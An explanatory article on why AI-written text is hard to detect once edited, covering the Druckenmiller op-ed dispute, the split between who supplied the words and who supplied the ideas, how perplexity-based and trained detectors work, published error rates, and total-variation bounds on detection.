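# Why AI-generated text is hard to detect after editing, and why human writing from AI outlines is hard to verify

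## What "written with AI" can mean

AI-text detection means judging from a piece of writing whether an AI model such as ChatGPT contributed to it. The usual tool is a detector, software that scores a finished text for signs that AI produced or changed its wording. Teachers, editors and publishers run detectors on work submitted under a person's name. They often want to know about more than the wording, because people use "written with AI" for anything from a corrected spelling to an essay its named author has barely read.

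That ambiguity was central to an argument over a newspaper column in August 2026. On 24 August, *The Wall Street Journal* published "Let the Bond Market Speak", in which the investor Stanley Druckenmiller criticised US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent for intervening in the bond market. The economist Claudia Sahm posted the result from Pangram, a commercial detector: "100 percent of this text is AI." Druckenmiller told NOTUS "of course I used AI", but denied that it had written "the whole thing" and said he had rejected many of its suggestions (*Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller's WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*). Paul Gigot, who edits the Journal's opinion pages, stood by the piece, and the Journal added no disclosure. *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed* (Nover, 2026) reported Gigot's view that what counted was whether a column "reflects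 an author's original argument", and that nobody could doubt this one was Druckenmiller's genuine opinion.

Sahm's post and Gigot's defence could both be right because they address different questions. Pangram's result concerns prose provenance (who or what produced a text's words), while Gigot was talking about idea provenance (who or what produced its claims, events and organisation). Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) use the op-ed to introduce this distinction in *IDEALENS*. They also point out that Gigot offered no evidence from the writing process, such as chat logs. Their experimental detector gave the op-ed a 98.3% probability of having AI ideas, above its 86.3% cut-off, but they caution that a model's prediction is not direct evidence of how anyone worked. The public therefore has Druckenmiller's admission about the words, but little evidence about the ideas beyond his and his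 editor's statements.

Gigot's supporters had a decent argument from precedent, since politicians and chief executives have long put their names to columns that somebody else wrote. In a follow-up piece quoted in NextDraft's *By and Byline*, Gigot asked how different that was from using AI to streamline an essay. The comparison works well enough for the wording but less well for the ideas, because a speechwriter can supply arguments as well as phrases, and it is unclear whether AI supplied any arguments here.

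### Eight versions of one letter

Suppose a parent wants to write to the local paper to complain about a closed footbridge. The versions of the letter below are ordered roughly from written without AI to written entirely by AI.

1. Unaided writing. The parent writes: "The footbridge on Mill Lane shut in March. My daughter walks to school the long way now, past the quarry lorrys, and its twenty minutes more each way. The council say they are waiting for a part."
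2. Spelling correction. AI changes "lorrys" to "lorries" and "its" to "it's", and leaves the rest alone.
3. Polishing. AI revises the wording of the parent's whole draft: "Since the Mill Lane footbridge closed in March, my daughter has had to take a longer route to school alongside quarry lorries, adding twenty minutes to each journey. The council says it is still awaiting a part."
4. Gap filling. The parent writes the first and last sentences and asks AI for something to go between them: "The footbridge on Mill Lane shut in March. For many families, a simple school run has become a daily test of patience. The council say they are waiting for a part."
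5. Human prose from an AI outline. The parent asks AI for a plan. It proposes opening with the date, following one child's detour, comparing the price of a temporary bridge with the price of school taxis, and closing with a demand. The parent then writes every word: "Mill Lane lost its footbridge in March. We go round by the quarry, my daughter counting lorries, and turn up late and cross. Hiring a bridge can't cost more than all those taxis. So hire one."
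6. AI prose from a human outline. The parent jots down the facts in version 1 and AI writes them up: "Since March, a closed footbridge has reshaped our mornings. My daughter's walk to school now takes twenty minutes longer each way and runs beside quarry lorries. The reason for the delay? A single missing part."
7. Human-edited AI text. AI drafts a letter from a one-line request, and the parent cuts and rewords it: "A footbridge gets people across a stream, and since March ours hasn't. Families and neighbours miss it every day. The council should act now."
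8. Untouched AI draft. Before the parent's edits, that letter read: "A footbridge is more than a way across a stream; it is a lifeline for families and neighbours. Since March, our community has felt its absence every day. The time for the council to act is now."

Researchers have divided this range in several ways. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024) sorts texts by the level of human intervention, and includes the awkward case of machine translation, where a person determines the content and structure but a model produces the final wording. In *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) use four levels: human writing, surface editing by AI, AI reorganisation of content a person supplied, and text that AI develops from only a topic. They also warn, in a point that applies to every such scale, that the degree of AI involvement is a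 property of the writing process and cannot be read directly from a detector's output.

### Why one line is not enough

Version 5 is the one that spoils the ordering. Rank the letters by who chose the words and it belongs beside version 1, ahead of the spelling correction. Rank them by who thought of the content and it belongs near version 8. A table with two dimensions copes better:

| | Human supplied the words | AI supplied the words |
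|---|---|---|
| Human supplied the ideas | Unaided writing (1); spelling correction (2) | AI-polished text (3); AI prose from a human outline (6) |
| AI supplied the ideas | Human prose from an AI outline (5) | Untouched AI draft (8) |

Two versions don't fit in a single box. In the gap-filled letter (4), the outer sentences belong in the top left and the middle sentence in the bottom right, because AI chose both what that sentence claims and how it is worded. The edited AI draft (7) starts in the bottom right and moves left with each sentence the parent rewrites.

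Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *D2C-Routing* that a detector that reduces this table to one number can give middling scores to both human ideas in AI words and AI ideas in human words, although they are opposites. Scoring the human share directly doesn't help much either. *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (2026) examined a measure of human contribution based on how much a writer's prompt helps a language model predict the finished article. A few meaningless strings in the prompt raised the score more than the article's key ideas did.

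Chen and colleagues take the split between content and expression from *Decoupling Content and Expression* (2025), which introduced a widely used set of test texts called HART. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) makes clear that the HART texts in the bottom-left box are AI drafts that a model, a tool or a person later revised. They resemble version 7, though the reviser is not always a person, so a high score on them is weak evidence about version 5. Rajendhran and colleagues had to collect their own small set of stories that people wrote from AI outlines.

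Researchers also disagree about whether a text's organisation is part of its ideas. HART counts a human draft as human in content even after AI has reorganised it to improve its logical flow. Rajendhran and colleagues count organisation among the ideas, so the same draft would have partly AI ideas under their definition. Schnell's *Who Wrote This?* (2026) lists ideas and structure as separate dimensions, along with words, revision and the writer's dependence on help. Two dimensions are enough for most of the cases here, but an instructor who marks students on how they build an argument may well want structure as a third.

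### Segmented and blended text

Mixed texts also differ in whether the human and AI contributions can be separated, which determines what a detector could report about them. Version 4 is segmented mixed text, in which each passage belongs to either a person or AI, so a reader who knew its history could mark the AI sentence. Version 3 is blended, because the parent decided what every clause would say and AI decided how to say it, so both contributed to the same sentences. In *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) call these two kinds heterogeneous and homogeneous, and they hold that a paragraph stays mixed even if AI replaces every word in it with a synonym.

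Asking which parts AI wrote makes sense for segmented text, but for blended text it is more useful to ask how heavily AI changed the whole, and a percentage of AI text becomes hard to interpret. *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Pangram labels a piece "AI" when it finds more than 80% of the text to be AI-generated. Of 310 guest columns from three American newspapers, Pangram labeled 10 "AI" and found another 40 to be partly AI. One column that scored 100% was by the provost of Dartmouth College, who said he had written it from his own thinking, then used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check the grammar. Druckenmiller, who says he writes everything using AI, also had a column score 100%. These are the writers' own accounts, but if they are accurate, the same score covers both a human draft refined with AI and a column by someone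 who uses AI for all his writing.

People often ask AI to change existing text. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations by topic in *How People Use ChatGPT*. In the passage that Thai and colleagues quote, about two-thirds of the messages in the writing category asked ChatGPT to modify the user's text instead of creating new text. David Deming, one of the study's researchers, reported in the newsletter forklightning that writing made up 28.1% of all messages, editing or critiquing supplied text 10.6%, and translation 4.5%. Deming's examples for the Harvard Gazette (2025) included "cutting 1,000 words down to 800". A *Financial Times* columnist got into trouble for a similar use in the same month as Druckenmiller, because AI had condensed the columnist's longer draft and the newspaper bans AI from the writing process.

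The two-thirds figure counts messages, so it doesn't measure the share of finished documents that AI has edited. It is also more than a year old, and text that users paste in may itself have come from AI. Still, testing a detector only on versions 1 and 8 leaves out much of what people do with AI.

### Counting a detector's mistakes

Measuring a detector means running it on texts whose history the tester already knows. Here is an invented trial with 100 texts, half of them AI drafts:

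| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI drafts | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Other texts | 2 | 48 | 50 |

The false positive rate is the share of texts without the AI use in question that the detector flags, here 2 out of 50, or 4%. The false negative rate is the share of texts with that AI use that it misses, here 10 out of 50, or 20%. Both depend on the threshold, the score above which the detector flags a text. With a higher threshold, the detector wrongly flags fewer writers but misses more AI drafts. Testers often choose a threshold that gives a set rate for one error and accept the resulting rate for the other. Rajendhran and colleagues, for example, set their threshold so that the detector would flag 1% of a large collection of human documents.

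AUROC summarizes a detector's performance without depending on any one threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text. With 50 of each there are 2,500 pairs, and if the AI text has the higher score in 2,400 of them, the AUROC is 0.96. A detector that guesses gets about 0.5. You can't calculate AUROC from the table above, which records only which side of one threshold each text fell on. A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee few false accusations at the threshold a school or newspaper uses.

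The chance that a flagged text really is AI-generated depends on both the detector's error rates and how common AI texts are among those checked. Schnell gives the example of a detector that catches 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. Among 10,000 essays of which 1% are AI, it flags 95 correctly and 495 wrongly, so about 16% of its flags are right. If half the essays are AI, 95% of its flags are right.

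All of these numbers depend on what counts as AI use. Suppose the two "other texts" that the detector flagged were human drafts polished by AI, and the remaining 48 were written without AI. A teacher who forbids AI drafts but allows polishing would count both flags as false positives, while an editor who forbids any AI wording would count them as correct, which lowers the false positive rate from 4% to zero with the same detector scores. A Pangram spokesperson gave Albergotti a false positive rate of 0.01%. If the provost's account is true, his column would count as a false positive under some definitions of AI use but not others.

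### What a low score leaves open

A high score is evidence about wording, and its strength depends on how rarely people write that way unaided. A low score is harder to interpret. Version 1 might get one because no AI was involved, version 7 because the parent took out "lifeline" and "the time to act is now", and version 5 because AI supplied none of the sentences. Detectors rely on traces in the wording, so a fairly small change to the words can hide an AI draft. Unaided writing leaves no comparable trace, so no finished text can show that its writer did without AI. A parent who thought of the taxis alone and a parent who got them from a chatbot's plan could send the paper the same four sentences.

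## How detectors score a finished text

A detector computes a score from the words of a text. Some detectors use an ordinary language model to measure how predictable the wording is, and others are classifiers trained on examples of human and AI writing. Both kinds work without help from the company whose AI wrote the text. Watermarking requires that help, because a watermark is a statistical pattern that a model's operator adds to the model's word choices.

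### Perplexity

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picking one, and repeating the process. A detector can run the same calculation on a finished text and record the probability the model gives to each token in it.

Take the sentence "The council repaired the bridge", and count each word as one token. These probabilities are invented:

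| Word | Probability, given the words before it |
|---|---|
| The | 0.2 |
| council | 0.05 |
| repaired | 0.02 |
| the | 0.5 |
| bridge | 0.1 |

Multiplying the five numbers gives 0.00001, the probability of the whole sentence. Long texts have tiny probabilities simply because they are long, and perplexity corrects for that. With n tokens, you take the nth root of the product and divide 1 by it. The fifth root of 0.00001 is 0.1, so the perplexity is 10, the same as if the model had been choosing among ten equally likely words at every position. Software does the sum with logarithms:

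perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ])

The natural logarithms of the five probabilities add up to −11.5. Their average is −2.3, and exp(2.3) is 10 again.

If the council repaired the trombone instead, and the model gives "trombone" a probability of 0.0001, the perplexity rises to about 40. AI models mostly pick words to which they give a high probability, so their writing tends to have low perplexity. The simplest detector flags any text whose perplexity is below some cut-off. It can wrongly flag human writing, because plenty of that is predictable too, such as cover letters. It can also miss AI writing when an odd request makes the text look unpredictable. If somebody asked for a story about a council that restores brass instruments, "trombone" was a probable word given that request, but the detector has only the story.

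### Allowing for what else could have come next

Fast-DetectGPT, a method from 2023, compares the text with other wordings that the model might have produced. At each position the software considers the words that could have stood there, leaving the earlier words as they are. The score is:

score = (log p(text) − μ) / σ

Here μ is the average log-probability of the alternatives and σ is their standard deviation. *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes the assumption behind the score, that altered versions of an AI text should consistently be less probable than the original. A high score therefore suggests that AI wrote the text.

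The bridge and trombone versions of the council sentence differ only in the last word, so they have the same alternatives. Suppose those alternatives have an average log-probability of −15 and a standard deviation of 3.5. The bridge version, at −11.5, scores (−11.5 + 15) / 3.5 = 1, and the trombone version, at −18.4, scores about −1. Where many different words would fit, the alternatives are improbable too, so an unusual word counts for less than it does in plain perplexity.

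Binoculars, which *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024) introduced, makes a similar correction with two related language models. It divides the logarithm of the text's perplexity by the logarithm of its cross-perplexity:

score = log(perplexity) / log(cross-perplexity)

To calculate the cross-perplexity, the software takes every possible next word, finds how improbable one model rates it, and averages the results, weighting each word by the probability the other model gives it. It then averages over all the positions in the text. This measures how hard the next word was to predict, whichever word the writer chose. If the log of the cross-perplexity is 3.2, the bridge sentence scores 2.3 / 3.2, or 0.72, and the trombone sentence scores 1.15. Low Binoculars scores suggest AI. A peculiar topic raises both the numerator and the denominator, so it distorts the score less than it would distort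 the numerator alone. Adam and colleagues say they designed the score this way to allow for words that would be unlikely without a very specific prompt.

Neither method needs labelled training examples, but both work best when the scoring model is similar to the model that wrote the text. This has become a problem with newer models. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, ran Binoculars on short non-fiction articles. It caught all 30 articles by GPT-4o, but only 22 of 30 by OpenAI's o1-pro, released a few months later. Adam and colleagues tested Binoculars, using two Llama 2 models from 2023 for scoring, on essays by GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast. At a threshold that flagged 1% of human texts, Binoculars caught 42% of the AI essays and Fast-DetectGPT caught 33%. On product reviews, they caught about 1% and 0.1%.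 Most of the team that ran this test works for GPTZero, which sells a competing detector, and newer scoring models might do better. Still, either tool is likely to miss a lot of AI text when run with old models.

### Trained classifiers

The main commercial detectors are trained classifiers. Their developers collect texts, label each one as human or AI, and feed them to a neural network that outputs a probability for each label. After every batch, the training software adjusts the network's weights to raise the probabilities of the correct labels. Over millions of examples, the network learns whatever patterns distinguish the human texts from the AI ones.

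A neural network can learn to separate human from AI training examples by differences unrelated to who wrote them. If all the human examples were restaurant reviews and all the AI examples were history essays, it could get every answer right by recognising food. To prevent this, Pangram's developers pair each human text with a "mirror", an AI text of the same kind and similar length on the same subject. A person's review of a noodle bar is paired with an AI review of the same noodle bar, so the network has to use differences other than subject. The developers also run the classifier over large collections of human text, make mirrors of the texts it wrongly flags, and train it again. Epoch AI, a research group that tested three commercial detectors in June 2026, notes that Pangram credits this "hard-negative mining" with pushing its false positive rate towards zero.

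GPTZero's training set has about 28.5 million documents, most of them news and web articles. Adam and colleagues give examples of accidental differences between the human and AI texts that can spoil such data. In one collection of scientific papers, the human texts were all in lower case with stray spaces around the punctuation, while the AI texts had normal capitals and spacing. A network trained on them could have learned to detect capital letters. The developers look for these differences with statistical checks and by reading samples.

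GPTZero's 2026 paper describes a supervised neural network, which the developers chose because such networks do better than perplexity-style measures on the kinds of text they were trained on. Epoch AI gives an out-of-date description, in which GPTZero relies on perplexity and on "burstiness", meaning how much the perplexity varies across a text. The network estimates the probabilities that a document is human, AI or mixed, and also scores individual sentences. The software splits documents that are too long to process at once, combines the scores of the parts, and makes a final adjustment meant to reduce false positives.

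The mixed label exists because a single percentage is ambiguous. Adam and colleagues point out that a score of 50% could mean certainty that half the text is AI-generated, or a 50% probability that all of it is. Pangram 4, released in July 2026, also has three labels, but it reports a single assistance score as well. According to eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review*, the score is the probability that the text is AI-generated plus half the probability that it is AI-assisted. A text with a 100% probability of being AI-assisted would therefore score 0.5, as would a text with a 50% probability of being entirely AI-generated and a 50% probability of being entirely human-written. Pangram's documentation warns that the score is not the probability of the displayed label.

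The training labels are also ambiguous. Rajendhran and colleagues explain that prose detectors learn from documents whose ideas and words come from the same source, because these are easy to collect. Developers can take human texts from before ChatGPT and generate AI texts whenever they like. This is also true of mirrors, since the human text supplies only the subject and AI decides both what to say about it and how to say it. GPTZero goes further than most by also training on human drafts that AI has polished, but most of the training data still comes from texts whose ideas and words are both human or both AI.

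A classifier could in principle be responding to an AI's ideas rather than its wording. Rajendhran and colleagues tested this by training two detectors from the same base model, with the same documents and labels, but giving one the full texts and the other only paraphrased outlines. They then had AI write new documents from detailed outlines of human texts. The full-text detector flagged 86.5% of these and the outline detector flagged 6.8%, so the full-text detector evidently relied on wording.

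### The measurable style of AI writing

A neural network doesn't come with a readable account of what it has learned. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, took a simpler approach that does. The three researchers, at Boston University, reduced each text to 14 measurements:

- six about vocabulary and length: lexical diversity, lexical density, the share of long words, the number of words, the number of sentences, and the average sentence length
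- three about characters: the shares of vowels, consonants and punctuation
- the depth of the most complicated sentence's grammatical structure
- two about how often words recur: entropy and burstiness
- two readability formulas, Gunning Fog and Linsear Write

Shan and colleagues calculated these measurements for about 5,000 human texts and 40,000 AI texts. The AI texts came from eight models with downloadable weights, two each from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and GPT-OSS families. The texts were Wikipedia articles, WikiHow guides, scientific abstracts, Reddit answers and Reddit stories. The classifier was a logistic regression, which multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. They trained it on 80% of a balanced sample, tested it on the rest, and repeated the procedure ten times.

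The detector used only 14 numbers and had no access to the meaning of the text, but it was right 91.74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy within each domain was similar, from 92.6% to 95.8%. It varied more between the models that wrote the text, from 92% to 99% for seven of them but only 79.45% for GPT-OSS 120B. In a smaller test on two commercial models, it was 82.1% for Gemini 3 Flash and 78.6% for GPT-5.4 mini. Accuracy on text from commercial chatbots is probably closer to these figures than to the overall 92%.

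Two measurements did much of the work in nearly every condition. Lexical diversity, which reflects how many different words a text uses, averaged two standard deviations higher in AI text than in human text. Entropy averaged one standard deviation higher. This may seem to contradict the claim that AI writing is predictable, but the entropy here concerns only how evenly a text spreads its word count over its vocabulary. A writer can avoid repeating words and still choose the expected one every time. (Think of a news report in which nobody "says" anything twice, because they also note, explain and add.)

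In the next part of the study, three of the larger models edited 1,000 human texts in response to 31 prompts, which ranged from fixing the grammar to reorganising the structure. After some exclusions, this gave 273,420 edited versions. These had slightly higher lexical diversity and slightly lower entropy than the originals, so editing did not produce a weaker version of the pattern in AI drafts. The most consistent change was a fall in lexical density, which had been little use for identifying AI drafts. Lexical density is the share of words that carry content ("bridge", "repair") as opposed to grammar ("the", "of").

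The same 14 measurements separated AI-edited texts from AI-generated ones with an AUROC of 0.98, but from human ones with an AUROC of only 0.80. A detector's performance on AI drafts is therefore a poor guide to its performance on human drafts that AI has revised. EditLens, a neural detector built to recognise AI edits, reached 0.97 on the comparison with human texts, so editing does leave traces that the 14 measurements don't capture. All the texts were in English, and all three editors were models with downloadable weights, so it is unclear how far these findings extend to commercial chatbots.

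### Accuracy on unedited text

The leading commercial detectors now make few mistakes on unedited AI text. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, in six genres from novels to restaurant reviews, and had four AI models write a counterpart to each. Two research centres at the University of Chicago, where both researchers work, funded the study, along with a research programme run by Google, which makes one of the four models. The researchers declared no conflicts of interest.

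Jabarian and Imas's main results are something of a best case, because they tuned the thresholds on the same texts they were testing. For each detector and genre, they chose the threshold that gave the largest gap between the share of AI texts caught and the share of human texts wrongly flagged. The best thresholds varied widely. For the detector Originality.ai, the best threshold was 0.0032 for novels and 0.72 for résumés, so a score of 0.5 did not mean a 50% chance that a text was AI-generated. When Jabarian and Imas used 0.5 throughout, Originality.ai missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4. With tuned thresholds, it missed less than 5% in every genre.

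They also tested an older free detector trained on text from GPT-2, a 2019 model. Even with tuned thresholds, it wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of human passages, depending on the genre. Some institutions may have formed their opinion of AI detection from tools like this one, but its results are a poor guide to current products.

Newer tests use more recent detector versions. GPTZero reran the Chicago texts with its December 2025 model. Epoch AI collected 495 pre-2022 human passages by 99 authors and generated 297 AI passages from short prompts with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives the company's own figures for Pangram 4, and Rajendhran and colleagues calculated an average for it over a large set of existing benchmarks.

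| Test | Who ran it | Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | University of Chicago | Pangram (2025) | 0 to 0.75%, by genre | 0 to 2%, by genre and model |
| | | GPTZero (2025) | 0 to 2.4% | 0 to 7% |
| Chicago texts again | GPTZero | Pangram (2025) | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| | | GPTZero (Dec. 2025) | 0.05% | 0.7% |
| June 2026 test | Epoch AI | Pangram 3.3.2 | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 |
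| | | GPTZero (May 2026) | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 |
| Glickenhaus and colleagues | Pangram | Pangram 4 | 0.0041% | 0.34% |
| Rajendhran and colleagues | University of Maryland and others | Pangram 4 | 0.3% | 2.7% |

Pangram came out ahead in the Chicago test, but GPTZero did in a test it ran itself. Such conflicting results are common. Adam and colleagues report that Pangram 3.1 missed 12.8% of AI-written scientific abstracts, while their own detector missed 0.8%. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), the company's description of a later version, lists no misses among 48,443 pieces of AI academic writing. Both results could be true, since the versions and the texts were different. Adam and colleagues warn that companies can cherry-pick favourable tests as long as there is no standard one.

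Epoch AI's result is more reassuring because Epoch AI doesn't sell a detector, but its sample was small. It found no false positives in 495 texts, which would not be surprising even if the true false positive rate were 0.5%.

The false positive rate of 0.0041% for Pangram 4 comes from a million English texts in FineWeb, a collection of web pages, according to eesel AI. The Decoder, a news site, reported it in a headline as one mistake per 24,000 documents. Rajendhran and colleagues found a rate about 70 times higher on their benchmarks, or about 30 false positives in every 10,000 human texts instead of less than one. Their paper is not fully independent of the company, because one of its authors, Jenna Russell, is also an author of the Pangram 4 report. Averages over different collections can easily differ by this much, because some kinds of writing are harder to classify than others. For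 Pangram 3.3, Masrour and colleagues give a false positive rate of 0.02% for English academic writing and 0.49% for poetry. They also say that lists, instructions and templated writing are more likely to cause false positives. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) adds that the documentation for Pangram 4.1 lists AI translations and reference sections as out of scope.

The Pangram 4 abstract also gives an AUROC of 0.9916 alongside those two error rates, which is too low for all three numbers to describe the same score on the same documents. A detector that catches 99.66% of AI texts while flagging almost no human ones must have an AUROC of at least 0.996 on those texts.

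All the AI texts in the table came from fairly ordinary requests. Epoch AI also gave each model five passages by a particular author and asked for a new piece in that author's style. Nobody edited these pieces, but Pangram missed 10% of them, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. For scientific writing, the three detectors missed between 24% and 29%. So the low error rates in the table depend on the AI writing in its usual style, which a prompt alone can change.

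### Expert human readers

Some people can identify AI-generated text about as well as detection software. Russell and colleagues at the University of Maryland, Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst hired freelancers to read articles of under 1,000 words and decide whether a person or AI had written each one. The human articles came from eight American publications, including *The New York Times* and *National Geographic*. Each had an AI-generated counterpart with the same title and subtitle.

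Four of the readers seldom or never used AI for writing, and they did little better than chance. They caught 57% of the AI articles but also flagged about half of the human ones, yet they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average. Five others regularly used AI in jobs such as editing and copywriting. Without any training or feedback, they were right most of the time, and their majority vote was wrong on only 1 of 300 articles, an o1-pro article that three of them took for human writing.

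In two of the five batches of articles, a model had reworded the AI text. On the other three, where the AI text was unaltered, the experts' majority vote caught 89 of 90 AI articles and wrongly flagged none of the 90 human ones. Pangram caught all 90 AI articles and wrongly flagged one human article. GPTZero caught 82 and wrongly flagged none. GPTZero has objected that the study used its January 2025 version, which the paper does not mention. Masrour and colleagues report that Pangram 3.3 classifies all 300 articles in the five batches correctly, but caution that companies can train on any public benchmark. Russell and Iyyer, two of the study's three authors, have since published research with Pangram's staff.

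The majority vote hides large differences between individual readers. Over all 300 articles, the best of the five caught 97% of the AI-generated ones and the worst caught 59%. The worst reader relied too much on informality as a sign of a human writer and, after doing well on earlier articles, caught only 5 of the 30 by o1-pro. Another relied heavily on words that ChatGPT overuses. Claude overuses different words, and in the batch containing its articles, this reader missed 20% of them and wrongly flagged 30% of the human ones. An editor who asks only one experienced colleague could get a judgement as unreliable as those of these two readers.

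The readers also gave reasons for their judgements, which a percentage score doesn't include. Their most common clues were particular words, such as "crucial" and "testament", then formulaic sentences and vaguely optimistic endings. The inexperienced readers also looked at vocabulary, but they treated any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. They also expected people to have better grammar than AI, but people make more mistakes. Russell and colleagues paid each reader $2 per article, so a panel of five cost $10, and each reader wrote a paragraph of reasons. Jabarian and Imas paid Pangram about two cents per passage.

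## Why editing weakens the evidence of where a text came from

Detectors catch nearly all unedited AI text because it differs from human writing in many small ways. A person who edits an AI draft removes some of those differences, and a person who writes from an AI outline never copies most of them. Detectors can't use differences that aren't in the text, and you can use basic probability theory to calculate how much this limits any detector, existing or future.

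### Total variation distance

Suppose that 60% of AI-written letters to a newspaper contain the word "crucial", compared with 20% of human ones. That is a gap of 0.4. Any other feature, or combination of features, would have a gap of its own. The total variation distance, or TV, is the largest gap that any feature can have, however complicated it is. More exactly, you take every possible set of texts, compare the probability that an AI text falls in the set with the probability that a human text does, and keep the biggest difference:

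TV = max over all sets E of [P(AI text is in E) − P(human text is in E)]

TV is 0 if AI and people produce every text with the same probability, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

It also determines the lowest error rate a detector can achieve. The smallest possible sum of the false positive and false negative rates is 1 − TV, as Polyanskiy and Wu (2023) prove in the textbook *Information Theory*. If "crucial" were the only difference between AI and human letters, TV would be 0.4. Flagging every letter that contains the word would miss 40% of AI letters and wrongly flag 20% of human ones. These rates add up to 60%, and no other rule could achieve a lower sum.

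Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned TV into a limit on AUROC. At any threshold, the texts that a detector flags form a set. The share of AI texts in that set can therefore exceed the share of human texts in it by at most TV, and of course it can't exceed 100%. Now draw a graph of the share of AI texts caught against the share of human texts wrongly flagged, as the threshold moves. AUROC is the area under this curve, inside a square with sides of length 1. The limit puts a triangle in the square's top left corner out of reach, and the triangle's two short sides each have length 1 − TV. So:

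AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most AI texts a detector can catch while wrongly flagging 1% of human texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

If the total variation distance between human and AI text is 0.5, even the best possible detector would miss about half of the AI texts at a threshold that flags almost no human texts, despite an AUROC of 0.875.

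These are ceilings, and the best detector may not reach the one for AUROC. In the "crucial" example, the ceiling is 0.82, but the best detector gets only 0.70 because it cannot rank two letters that both contain the word. Sadasivan and colleagues show that a detector can reach the ceiling exactly, using an AI distribution they constructed for the purpose.

The bound holds for any two kinds of text, so it doesn't determine how large TV is in practice. To argue that detection is getting harder, Sadasivan and colleagues must also assume that more advanced models write more like people. They tested this on small neural networks that learned an artificial language, and on four sizes of GPT-2. To make the GPT-2 calculation manageable, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and recorded only which group each token belonged to. In both tests, TV fell as the models grew. This is weak evidence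 about current models, because sorting tokens into five groups discards most of the information a detector uses.

The prediction has not held up well so far for unedited text. The error rates that Rajendhran and colleagues found for Pangram 4 imply a TV of at least 0.97 on their benchmark texts.

Sadasivan and colleagues also discuss an objection to the bound. Language models choose words using a pseudorandom number generator, and the same starting number (the seed) always leads to the same text. A person is very unlikely to write any of the exact texts that the seeds produce, so strictly speaking TV is almost 1 and the bound rules out nothing. Sadasivan and colleagues reply that only someone who knows the seed could use this fact, because no detector could find the seed in a reasonable time. A company that watermarks its model's text is in a better position, because it has the secret key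 that determined the pseudorandom choices.

### Why more text can help

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a small total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text matters less if you have plenty of text. One letter containing "crucial" is weak evidence. But in fifty letters from the same source, you would expect about 30 to contain the word if the source is AI and about 10 if it is a person, so the two cases are hard to confuse.

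Their proof generalises this count. It takes the feature with the largest gap between AI and human texts, counts how many of the n samples have it, and puts the threshold halfway between the two expected counts. Each kind of error then has a probability of at most exp(−n × TV²/2). With a TV of 0.1, a thousand samples guarantee that both error rates are below 1%. With a TV of 0.05, the same guarantee requires four thousand, because the number of samples needed is proportional to 1/TV². Polyanskiy and Wu give the general result that adding independent samples never lowers the TV between the two collections, and that it approaches 1 exponentially fast if there was any difference to begin with.

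The experiments in Chakraborty and colleagues' paper fit this. On news stories and Wikipedia paragraphs, the AUROC of ready-made detectors rose from around 0.5 to 0.9 as the passages got longer. Paraphrasing the AI text with software lowered performance by about 15%, but longer passages still helped. However, the paper wrongly states that the best detector reaches the AUROC ceiling for every pair of distributions. The proof shows only that it achieves the smallest sum of errors, at a single threshold, and the "crucial" letters are a counterexample to the broader claim.

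The main result assumes that the samples are independent and come from the same source. Sentences in an essay are not independent, since they share a subject and a writer. Chakraborty and colleagues extend the result to sentences that depend on one another within a topic, and find that stronger dependence requires more samples. Sadasivan and colleagues answered that the samples may not exist. A teacher can't reasonably ask a student to write the same assignment several times, and a person may edit some of the AI text that an account posts.

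I don't think the two results conflict.

 

Sadasivan and colleagues' bound applies to whatever amount of text you have, and Chakraborty and colleagues' result describes how detection can improve as that amount grows. A publisher checking a 90,000-word novel has a much better chance of identifying its source than a teacher checking a 500-word essay. But more text helps only if it carries extra evidence about the source, and editing can prevent that.

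### From origin to final text

An edited or outline-based text is the end of a chain:

origin → plan or draft → final text

The origin is whoever or whatever produced the plan or draft. If the origin affects the final text only through the plan or draft, the total variation distance (TV) between final texts of human and AI origin can't be larger than the TV between their plans or drafts. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory.

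Suppose the parent complaining about the footbridge receives an unsigned draft from either a neighbour or a chatbot, and revises it without knowing which. The parent would revise the same draft in the same way whichever one wrote it, so the condition holds.

If a test could tell the final letters apart better than any test could tell the drafts apart, you could take a draft, have the parent edit it, and run the test on the result. This procedure would itself be a test of the draft, and it would beat the best possible test of the draft. That is a contradiction, so no such test can exist. This is true however the test works, so it applies to future detectors as well as current ones.

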